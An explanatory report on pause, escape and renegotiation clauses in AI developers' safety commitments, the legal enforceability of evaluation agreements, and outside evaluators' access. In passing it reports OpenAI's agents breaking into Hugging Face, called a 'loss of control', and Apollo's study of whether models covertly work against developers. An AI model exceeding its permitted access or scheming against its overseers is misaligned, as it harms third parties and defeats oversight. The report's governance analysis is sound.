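# Renegotiation and Pause Provisions in Commitments Between AI Developers and Overseers

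## What do AI developers promise their overseers, and how can those promises be paused or reopened?

AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect them from theft and misuse, and in some cases to hold a model back if it proves too dangerous. These promises are safety commitments, whether or not a court would enforce them. Nearly every commitment has terms that let someone stop the work, set an obligation aside or rewrite it, and much of the disagreement over what these commitments are worth is about those terms.

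Overseers are outside bodies that check a developer or can restrict it. They include regulators, state attorneys general, government testing institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and independent evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Developers also address many commitments to the public, which can read them but has little means of enforcing them.

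The promises take several legal forms. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model abilities call for which safeguards. A voluntary accord is a joint pledge by several developers, such as the White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026. A memorandum of understanding sets the terms of cooperation between one developer and one public body. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, used two of these to obtain access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). An evaluation contract gives an outside tester access to a model and sets out what the tester may do with it and publish about it. A statute imposes duties whether or not the developer agrees. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers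 to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A licence is an official permission without which a developer may not act at all.

### One failed test and four kinds of clause

An invented case shows how the terms differ. A developer plans to release a model, Tern, on March 15. On March 1 its testers run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, that bears on serious harm. They connect Tern to forty simulated company networks and record how many it can break into without human help. The developer's safety framework sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a commitment requires stronger safeguards or a stop, at ten networks. Tern breaks into fourteen. Above the threshold, the framework requires a safeguard, in this case a filter that blocks at least 99 percent of requests for help with an attack. The developer's filter blocks 80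 percent.

Real thresholds are seldom this precise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks, nine of which have capability thresholds, mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI will not release a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level above it, the safeguards must be in place during development. Somebody has to judge what "significantly" and "sufficiently" mean. Tern's threshold is numerical and doesn't require this judgment, so what happens next depends on which kind of clause the developer has written.

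Under a pause clause, specified work stops when a stated event occurs, but the developer's duty does not change. Tern's release is paused until the filter blocks 99 percent of attack requests in a repeat test. That result is the restart condition, the evidence or decision that ends the pause. It matters which work has to stop, because the developer's own staff may already be using Tern and the developer may be training its successor. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for withholding a dangerous model but not for stopping its development.

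An escape clause lets a party depart from an obligation in stated circumstances without breaking the commitment. Suppose that the 99 percent rule lapses once a competitor has released an equally capable model with no filter, and that a competitor did so in February. The developer can then release Tern on March 15 with its 80 percent filter and still keep its commitment. A waiver would have the same effect, but an overseer has to grant it in the particular case, whereas a developer can usually decide for itself whether the conditions of an escape clause have been met. Escape clauses are as old as the frameworks. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the general idea of a framework, recommended that developers leave themselves room to continue if others were racing ahead and every other remedy had failed. A developer using the clause was to tell its employees, its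 board and the state authorities that its work was no longer safe.

A renegotiation clause allows an obligation to be reopened and specifies who must agree to the new version. Tern's developer might decide that 99 percent is out of reach and propose 80 percent, which its filter already meets, together with identity checks on customers. If an overseer has to consent, the developer cannot release Tern until it does. If the developer need only publish its reasons, it can rewrite the rule on March 10 and release Tern on time, in full compliance. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them. So do the commitments that sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, commits the companies not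 to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. It also allows their approaches to "evolve in the future" without either government's agreement, provided the companies explain the changes publicly. Two-party agreements work differently, at least in form. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit new directives from the commerce secretary, and that the agreements it signed that year with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were drafted to be flexible.

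Staged deployment lets a developer widen access step by step, with a condition to meet before each step, instead of choosing between release and no release. On March 15 Tern might go to fifty vetted security firms, which use it to find and repair flaws in their clients' networks. Business customers get it when the filter reaches 95 percent and a month has passed without serious misuse, and everyone else gets it when the filter reaches 99 percent. The US government has adopted something similar. A voluntary framework it presented to leading developers in August 2026 lets them submit a model for review up to 30 days before release, and officials also keep a list of "trusted partners" who receive early access to the most powerful models. Both the framework and the list are secret, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

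One document can contain several of these terms. Until 2026, Anthropic's framework combined a pledge to pause, a right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and a general right to revise the policy. Readers who noticed the pledge understood the company's promise very differently from those who noticed the two rights.

### Why developers do not simply write fixed rules

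A commitment that could never be paused or reopened would need a complete list of tests and safeguards for models that do not exist yet, and nobody has been able to write one. When Anthropic drafted its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, write and run code, and operate a computer, and each ability brought its own risks. Anthropic (2026) says it specified the safeguards for the nearest levels of ability in detail and left the later levels largely undefined, hoping to define them when it knew more.

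Even with more knowledge, Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had crossed a threshold, though they had clearly come close. The problem was worst in biology. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In Tern's case, the testers may count fourteen break-ins and still not know whether the forty simulated networks resemble a real company's defences closely enough for the count to be meaningful.

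Some safeguards are beyond what any developer can supply alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. RAND judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A fixed rule requiring this standard would amount to a pause of unknown length. METR accepted that consequence in 2023, writing that a framework might commit its developer to pause indefinitely in the face of extreme capabilities.

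Anthropic gave this account while explaining why it was loosening its policy, and a developer has an interest in finding its own thresholds ambiguous. But METR had also warned in 2023, before any framework had come under strain, that the science of these evaluations was very new and that it might not be possible to build tests that catch early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. Some means of revision therefore seems unavoidable, though the developer should not necessarily control it.

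### The dispute over exits

Critics of exits hold that a promise is not a promise if the promisor can revise it at will. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took this view after Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. He argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that what remains is "only statements of intent", and that outsiders must either trust the company's leaders or not. He objects mainly that people had decided whether to support Anthropic based on what they took to be firm commitments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, as saying that its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied their hands. Anthropic benefited from people's trust while the pledge was in place, and the next developer to make a promise will find it harder to gain that trust.

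Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made the same objection from the overseer's side in 2024. They argued that evaluations are "meaningless" unless a regulator can block the release of a dangerous model, as a medicines regulator can block a drug. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* (2024) reported their case alongside the Seoul commitments. Later events have given them some support. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the index's reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the grades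 it awards, but less so about the weakened pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old policies with new ones.

The most developed case for allowing exits from these commitments comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of a framework and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that rigid promises about an unpredictable technology will often turn out to be wrong, and that a company that made one mainly to look good will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, discrediting safety work in general. A company that takes its promise seriously can instead come under pressure to avoid findings that would trigger it. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky reports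 "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He adds that if he had known people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy from the start.

He also argues that a promise can be useful without being unbreakable. He thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, without the framework. The framework made that resistance a declared goal of the whole company, which would be embarrassing to miss. The defences exist, but his claim about what would have happened without the framework is an insider's judgement and is hard to test.

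The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to halt just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it but should answer for breaking its word. Karnofsky concedes that "flexibility to do the right thing" is also flexibility to do nothing. The camps disagree about what consequences a developer should face for using an exit, and whether anyone else should have a say in that decision. Karnofsky's evidence has an implication for the second question that he does not pursue. If the people who count Tern's break-ins work for the company that loses money when the count passes ten, they will feel the pressure he describes. One remedy is to soften the consequence, as Anthropic did, and another is to have someone outside the company do the counting.

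### Timeline

- September 19, 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, takes effect, and Anthropic (2023) describes it as one that "will evolve over time".
- September 26, 2023: METR, then named ARC Evals, publishes the general case for such policies.
- May 21, 2024: The UK government announces the Seoul commitments.
- August 29, 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI.
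- May 2025: Anthropic activates its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution.
- December 2025: METR counts twelve published frameworks.
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause unilaterally.
- May 5, 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: The US government stops two models with an export-control order, before negotiating their return.
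- July 8, 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.4 of its framework, the fourth revision since February according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).
- August 4, 2026: The White House presents its unpublished review framework to leading developers.
- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes.

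## How does a promise to run evaluations differ from a binding contract?

A developer that promises to evaluate a model may have promised very little. Tern, the invented model discussed earlier, broke into fourteen simulated networks when its developer's threshold was ten. The developer could have promised only to run that test. It could also have promised to let an outsider run it, to publish the count, to hold Tern back if the count was too high, or to accept a penalty for releasing Tern anyway. People often assume a company has made all five promises when it has made only one or two. A developer that has promised only a test, an outside tester and a published result can do all three and still release Tern on March 15 without breaking its word.

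Most evaluation commitments cover only access or publication, and some cover less. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves a developer free to engage none. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said that outside testers, including METR, had examined early and near-final versions of its o3 model. But nondisclosure agreements covered their findings before release, and OpenAI had the final say over its system card, the report that accompanies a new model. A nondisclosure agreement is a binding contract, so the firmest obligation in this arrangement was the testers' duty of confidentiality.

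The Seoul commitments and most safety frameworks include promises to act on evaluation results, but the developer usually judges its own results and owes nobody anything if it judges them wrongly. Penalties come from statutes such as California's Senate Bill 53.

### What makes a promise enforceable

US courts enforce a promise as a contract when the parties have agreed on reasonably definite terms and each gives something in exchange for what the other gives. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats terms as definite enough if a court can tell from them whether someone has broken the promise and what remedy would fit. A promise can be binding even if the parties never thought about lawsuits, but a court will usually not enforce it if they made clear that they intended no legal obligation.

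The promise by Tern's developer would be definite enough for a judge to apply, since it specifies a filter that blocks 99 percent of attack requests. But it would lack an exchange, because a company that posts a policy on its website has not asked its readers for anything in return, and no reader has agreed to give the goodwill the company hopes to earn.

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, contained a promise that was fairly definite for such a document. The company wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", two of its levels of safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force had high-level thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated"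 and pointed to an October 2024 revision. No reader of the policy could sue for breach of contract, because none had given Anthropic anything in return for the promise.

The right to revise, which nearly every framework contains, can also keep a promise from being binding. Lawyers call a promise illusory if the person who makes it remains free not to perform, and an illusory promise cannot support a contract. Courts have applied this rule to arbitration schemes that employers could change. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court enforced such a scheme because the employer had to give notice first and could not apply the change to disputes it already knew about. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012), a federal appeals court applying Texas law refused to enforce one that the employer could change retroactively. A binding contract can therefore include a renegotiation clause, provided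 that the new rule applies only from then on. If Tern's developer could rewrite its threshold on March 10 for a test that Tern had failed on March 1, its promise would be illusory.

Normally only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it. An outsider can sue if the parties meant to give that outsider enforceable rights, but courts are reluctant to find that intent in agreements with the government. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had agreed with the federal health department to cap their prices for certain clinics. A county that ran some of those clinics sued over alleged overcharging, and the US Supreme Court ruled that it could not sue, even though the caps existed for the clinics' benefit. A voluntary agreement to test AI models would differ in one respect, because the drug makers' agreements restated duties from a statute that gave the clinics no right to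 sue. But a member of the public who feared Tern would still have a hard time suing to enforce its developer's contract with a testing institute.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is enough money to put the injured party where performance would have put it. This works better for a late delivery of wheat than for a missed safety test. An evaluator that a developer shuts out has lost some research and perhaps a fee, but the people the model might hurt are not parties to the contract. If money is inadequate, a court can order the developer to perform instead. An evaluator might obtain such an order because access to an unreleased model is unusual, though judges dislike supervising a working relationship for months.

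The parties also cannot simply add a large penalty to the contract to deter a breach. US courts enforce an agreed payment for breach when it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse when it is a punishment. If Tern's developer agreed to pay its outside tester $1 billion for releasing the model early, a court would very likely refuse to enforce the clause, because the tester's loss would be far smaller. A developer that sincerely wanted to accept a heavy penalty would do better with a statute or the conditions of a licence than with a private contract.

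### Claims that need no contract

Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, someone who relied on a promise can sometimes recover damages even if they gave nothing in return. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), a campaign worker gave two Minnesota newspapers damaging court records about an opposing candidate after reporters promised not to name him. The papers named him, and his employer fired him. Minnesota's highest court found no contract, since reporters and their sources do not ordinarily think they are making one. But after the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not bar his claim, the state court upheld $200,000 in damages because he had relied on the promise.

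People who took a job at Anthropic because of its pledge to pause might try the same argument. They would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a document that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise. If they succeeded, a court would probably award them the money they lost by relying on it, such as wages. It would be very unlikely to order the company to stop training a model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It must show that a company's statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. Companies write these policies alone and post them publicly, as they do with safety frameworks. Typically the company first accepts an order governing its future conduct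 and faces large fines only if it violates that order. Facebook accepted one in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching it. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the commission has been less able to go straight to court for refunds.

Section 5 is most useful against false statements about the present. Tern's developer would risk enforcement if it advertised a 99 percent filter while running an 80 percent one. If it openly lowered the target to 80 percent before release, the commission would have a much weaker case. Most frameworks allow such open revisions.

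State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and they don't need a contract with a developer to use them either. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

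Investors have a claim under federal securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to its share price and they lost money as a result. Courts give little weight to general claims about ethics. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had breached the company's ethics code, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". Specific claims are riskier for a company. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, a federal judge let investors proceed with a suit over what Massey had told them about its accident rates. A developer that says it takes safety seriously is closer to Hewlett-Packard's position, and one that claims to have tested every model before release is closer to Massey's. Any money from such a suit goes to investors rather than to people the model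 harmed.

### Testing agreements with the US government

The memoranda that the US AI Safety Institute signed in August 2024 were promises of access. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced early that month that the company was working on an agreement under which it "would provide" early access to its next model. NIST, the institute's parent agency, said the institute was "to receive access" and planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. That description includes no obligation for the companies to wait for the feedback or follow it.

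It is harder to know whether the memoranda are contracts. Agencies often use a memorandum of understanding for cooperation that neither side expects to enforce. But a court would look at the wording rather than the title, and access in return for expert feedback is a kind of exchange. If the memoranda are contracts, the government is the party that could sue Anthropic or OpenAI, and the most it could reasonably ask for is the promised access. CAISI's 2026 agreements are drafted flexibly, which helps the cooperation survive a change of policy but makes a breach harder to identify. They too cover testing and leave the release decision with the developer.

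President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework for dealings with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The White House has not published the resulting review framework of August 2026, and in September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release it. The secrecy also makes promises under the framework harder to enforce, because claims based on reliance or deception nearly always begin with something the company told people. Nobody can rely on a promise they have never seen, and a company can hardly mislead its customers or investors with one.

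### The White House Accord and its dates

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026 used stronger verbs. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to "implement robust internal controls" over its models and "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls. An independent board committee is to receive all the reports and see that any problems are "remediated".

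The signatories have therefore promised to act on what their auditors find, but they did not specify what counts as a problem, how quickly they must fix it, or whether the model stays in use in the meantime. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires publication. If Tern's developer had signed the Accord, its auditor could tell the board about the fourteen break-ins, and the board could decide that an 80 percent filter was a sufficient fix without anyone outside knowing.

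The Accord is weak on every element of a contract. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it establishes no common auditor and no single testing method, so a judge would have little to measure a company against. The government gave nothing identifiable in return. The signatories wrote that they were "committed" to the measures whether or not anyone required them, and that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) takes this to mean that the Accord does not support immediate legislation. Trump compared the document to a constitution (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*), but he also told reporters that it was "morally binding" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). These remarks would give a court little evidence of an intention to create legal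 obligations.

On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates. The White House's statement, quoted in a Reuters report (CNA, 2026), uses stronger verbs for some commitments than for others. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by December 31, and to announce by then how they would introduce their technical controls. They "committed to having in place" minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review their compliance.

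These dates make parts of the Accord definite for the first time. In January anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, and a company that falsely announced a hire would risk a claim of deception. The board review is only an aim. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet its December deadline with a signed engagement letter and no audit. If a signatory misrepresented its compliance, the FTC would be responsible for pursuing the deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force and took part in the meeting's talks on the deadlines.

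### What METR obtained from Anthropic

Legally enforceable promises are most likely to appear in agreements between developers and evaluators, because these have named parties, agreed terms and a clear exchange in which the developer provides access and the evaluator provides expert work. Anthropic's agreement with METR of October 15, 2026 is the most generous that a developer has announced. It makes METR an embedded evaluator, which is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, similar to an employee's.

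Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

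Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the hidden text. According to NDTV, METR said its report would describe the limits on its scope and access. These terms were negotiated. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

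Anthropic is building three tiers of access for external evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.

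Even a good publication clause leaves the evaluator dependent on being invited back. METR acknowledged this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), after an earlier pilot with several companies. It had sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But it said its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit" option for participants, and had led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it had refrained from making an unflattering claim. A court could do little about that, because METR was exercising its freedom to decide what to publish.

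### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

On September 12, 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations that examine AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It agreed to give them only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training.

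Under the terms Mowshowitz collected, Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. It cannot publish anything it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

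METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of what it learns.

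Critics quickly compared the agreements with the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had dictated different terms to each assessor and had kept the final say over much of the investigation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought they plausibly met OpenAI's obligations under the Accord, but concluded that they provided nothing like employee-level access. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

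Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the terms as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having such conversations at all, given what Altman had promised. OpenAI had fired the three, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration, so they may bear a grudge. But they had also worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew what outside evaluators needed.

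The available account of OpenAI's reply is second-hand, from Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which relays a report by the American broadcaster NPR. In that account, company spokesperson Gaby Raila said that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Part of the dispute was about a list of approved employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors could have substantive conversations only with people on the list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

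The lack of an industry standard reasonably explains why the terms differ between assessors, but it is a poor answer to the charge of breaking a pledge. Altman himself chose the comparison with an employee, and Anthropic had shown a month earlier that a developer could come close to giving assessors that level of access. METR had also proposed a usable definition in October, writing that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. The November terms fall short of that, but they are a large improvement on the summer, when the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total.

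None of the critics would have much chance of enforcing the pledge in court. Altman made it publicly and asked for nothing in return, and "employee-like" is vague. The signed agreements are much easier to enforce, but they contain only what OpenAI agreed to in November. When parties put their final terms in writing, US courts generally will not let one of them use earlier, broader promises to contradict those terms. Apollo could probably enforce its right to publish two reports, but Altman's earlier offer would not help it claim more.

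### Access without power over release

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic honour every term, an evaluator can investigate, publish its findings and complain about redactions, and the developer can still release the model. For example, *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its own work, shows that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026. Anthropic was also free to carry on after METR (2026) published its view in May that the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found the argument insufficiently rigorous and thought that a staff survey Anthropic had cited was little evidence of the overall risk.

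Timing also limits evaluators' influence. METR lists its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under October 20 and November 5. A review that arrives two months after the report can improve the next one, but it cannot delay a decision the company has already made. METR does evaluate some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and in those cases the developer can use the findings before release if it wishes. Among OpenAI's November agreements, the provision closest to the release decision is a follow-up assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. Transluce would then receive information on how test results affect releases, but that would not give it a say in them.

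Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The physical setup is similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only write about what it sees.

Contract law allows a stronger commitment. Tern's developer could agree not to release the model until its evaluator had confirmed the 99 percent result, and the evaluator could ask a court to block an early release. But the developer chooses the evaluator and decides whether to renew the contract. An evaluator with the power to block a release would face the same pressure that Karnofsky described among Anthropic's own staff, and it would have less money to resist it. A public overseer that the developer cannot dismiss is better placed to hold a veto.

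The table sets out what each instrument obliges a developer to do.

| Instrument | What is owed | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | Access to major new models before and after release | The government, if the memoranda are contracts | CAISI has since renegotiated them |
| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Access for testing | The government, on the same condition | The parties can revise the terms, which CAISI drafted to be flexible |
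| White House Accord, September 2026, with dates added in December | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee and the repair of any problems found | Nobody in contract; the FTC, state attorneys general or investors if a company misstates what it has done | A signatory can withdraw without legal penalty |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Employee-like access; publication without a veto, subject to narrow redactions | The two parties | Access continues for as long as the parties' terms allow |
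| Anthropic and SecureBio, 2026 | Material for a narrow review; publication only with approval | The two parties | With the review, after which Anthropic will consider wider access |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Selected models, data and staff; two public reports, subject to redaction and attestation | The two parties | After four months |
| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Access to records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | The two parties | With the assessment; a second one awaits agreement on scope |
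| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | The two parties | After six weeks, with a follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Access to the inner workings of models in training; some publication | The two parties | When the collaboration ends |

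## How does a pause clause work, from trigger to restart?

Whether an overseer can veto a release or a developer promises to stop itself, a pause clause has to settle six things: what starts the pause, what work stops, who decides, how long the pause lasts, what ends it and who bears the cost. Few documents settle them all. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding duties to stop in only seven. None fully explained when a stopped system may start again.

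### The six parts

The trigger can be a test result, an incident or a missed deadline. Tern's fourteen break-ins are a test result, which anyone can compare with the threshold of ten, but a test catches only the dangers its designers thought of. An incident can reveal what the tests missed, but somebody has to notice it, and the harm may already have happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A clause that started a pause only when the developer confirmed an incident would not have applied during those four days. The deadline trigger makes the other two harder to avoid. Without it, a developer that had to pause after failing a test would have a reason to skip the test.

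A pause can cover release, internal use, training or a combination of these. Outsiders can easily see whether a release has stopped, but halting releases does nothing about dangers inside the company. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. A pause on internal use would keep Tern's developer from using Tern to write code for its successor. A pause on training costs the most, because expensive computers stand idle or have to do other work.

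The developer must also be able to stop what it has promised to stop. Perez had two language models sort some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where someone might have stopped an AI agent but did not, they mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority. The percentages are rough because language models did the sorting, but anyone drafting a clause faces this problem. Tern's developer can hold the model back on March 1, but it could not recall Tern after letting the public download the weights.

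Someone has to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and someone has to decide whether the restart condition has been met. Either decision could be made by the developer, an evaluator, an agency or a court. A numerical threshold leaves them less to decide. If the developer alone decides whether the restart condition has been met, it can end the pause whenever it likes, however strict the trigger was.

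A pause can last a fixed number of days or until the developer meets the restart condition. Many clauses would sensibly use both, and then they need a default for when time runs out and the two sides still disagree. The default determines which side has to bargain. Suppose a 90-day pause on Tern begins on March 1. On May 30 the filter blocks 95 percent of attack requests. The developer thinks that is good enough and the evaluator does not. If the pause lapses, the developer can release Tern without conceding anything, so the evaluator has to offer something for more time, perhaps by accepting 97 percent instead of 99. If the pause continues, the developer has to improve the filter or offer some other safeguard.

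Whether a pause lapses or continues while the overseer is reviewing the model also determines who suffers when the overseer is slow. An understaffed evaluator may let a dangerous model out if the pause lapses, or keep a safe one off the market if it continues. For a model that could help attackers break into company networks, releasing a dangerous model is probably the worse mistake, which favours a continuing pause with a deadline for the overseer's reply.

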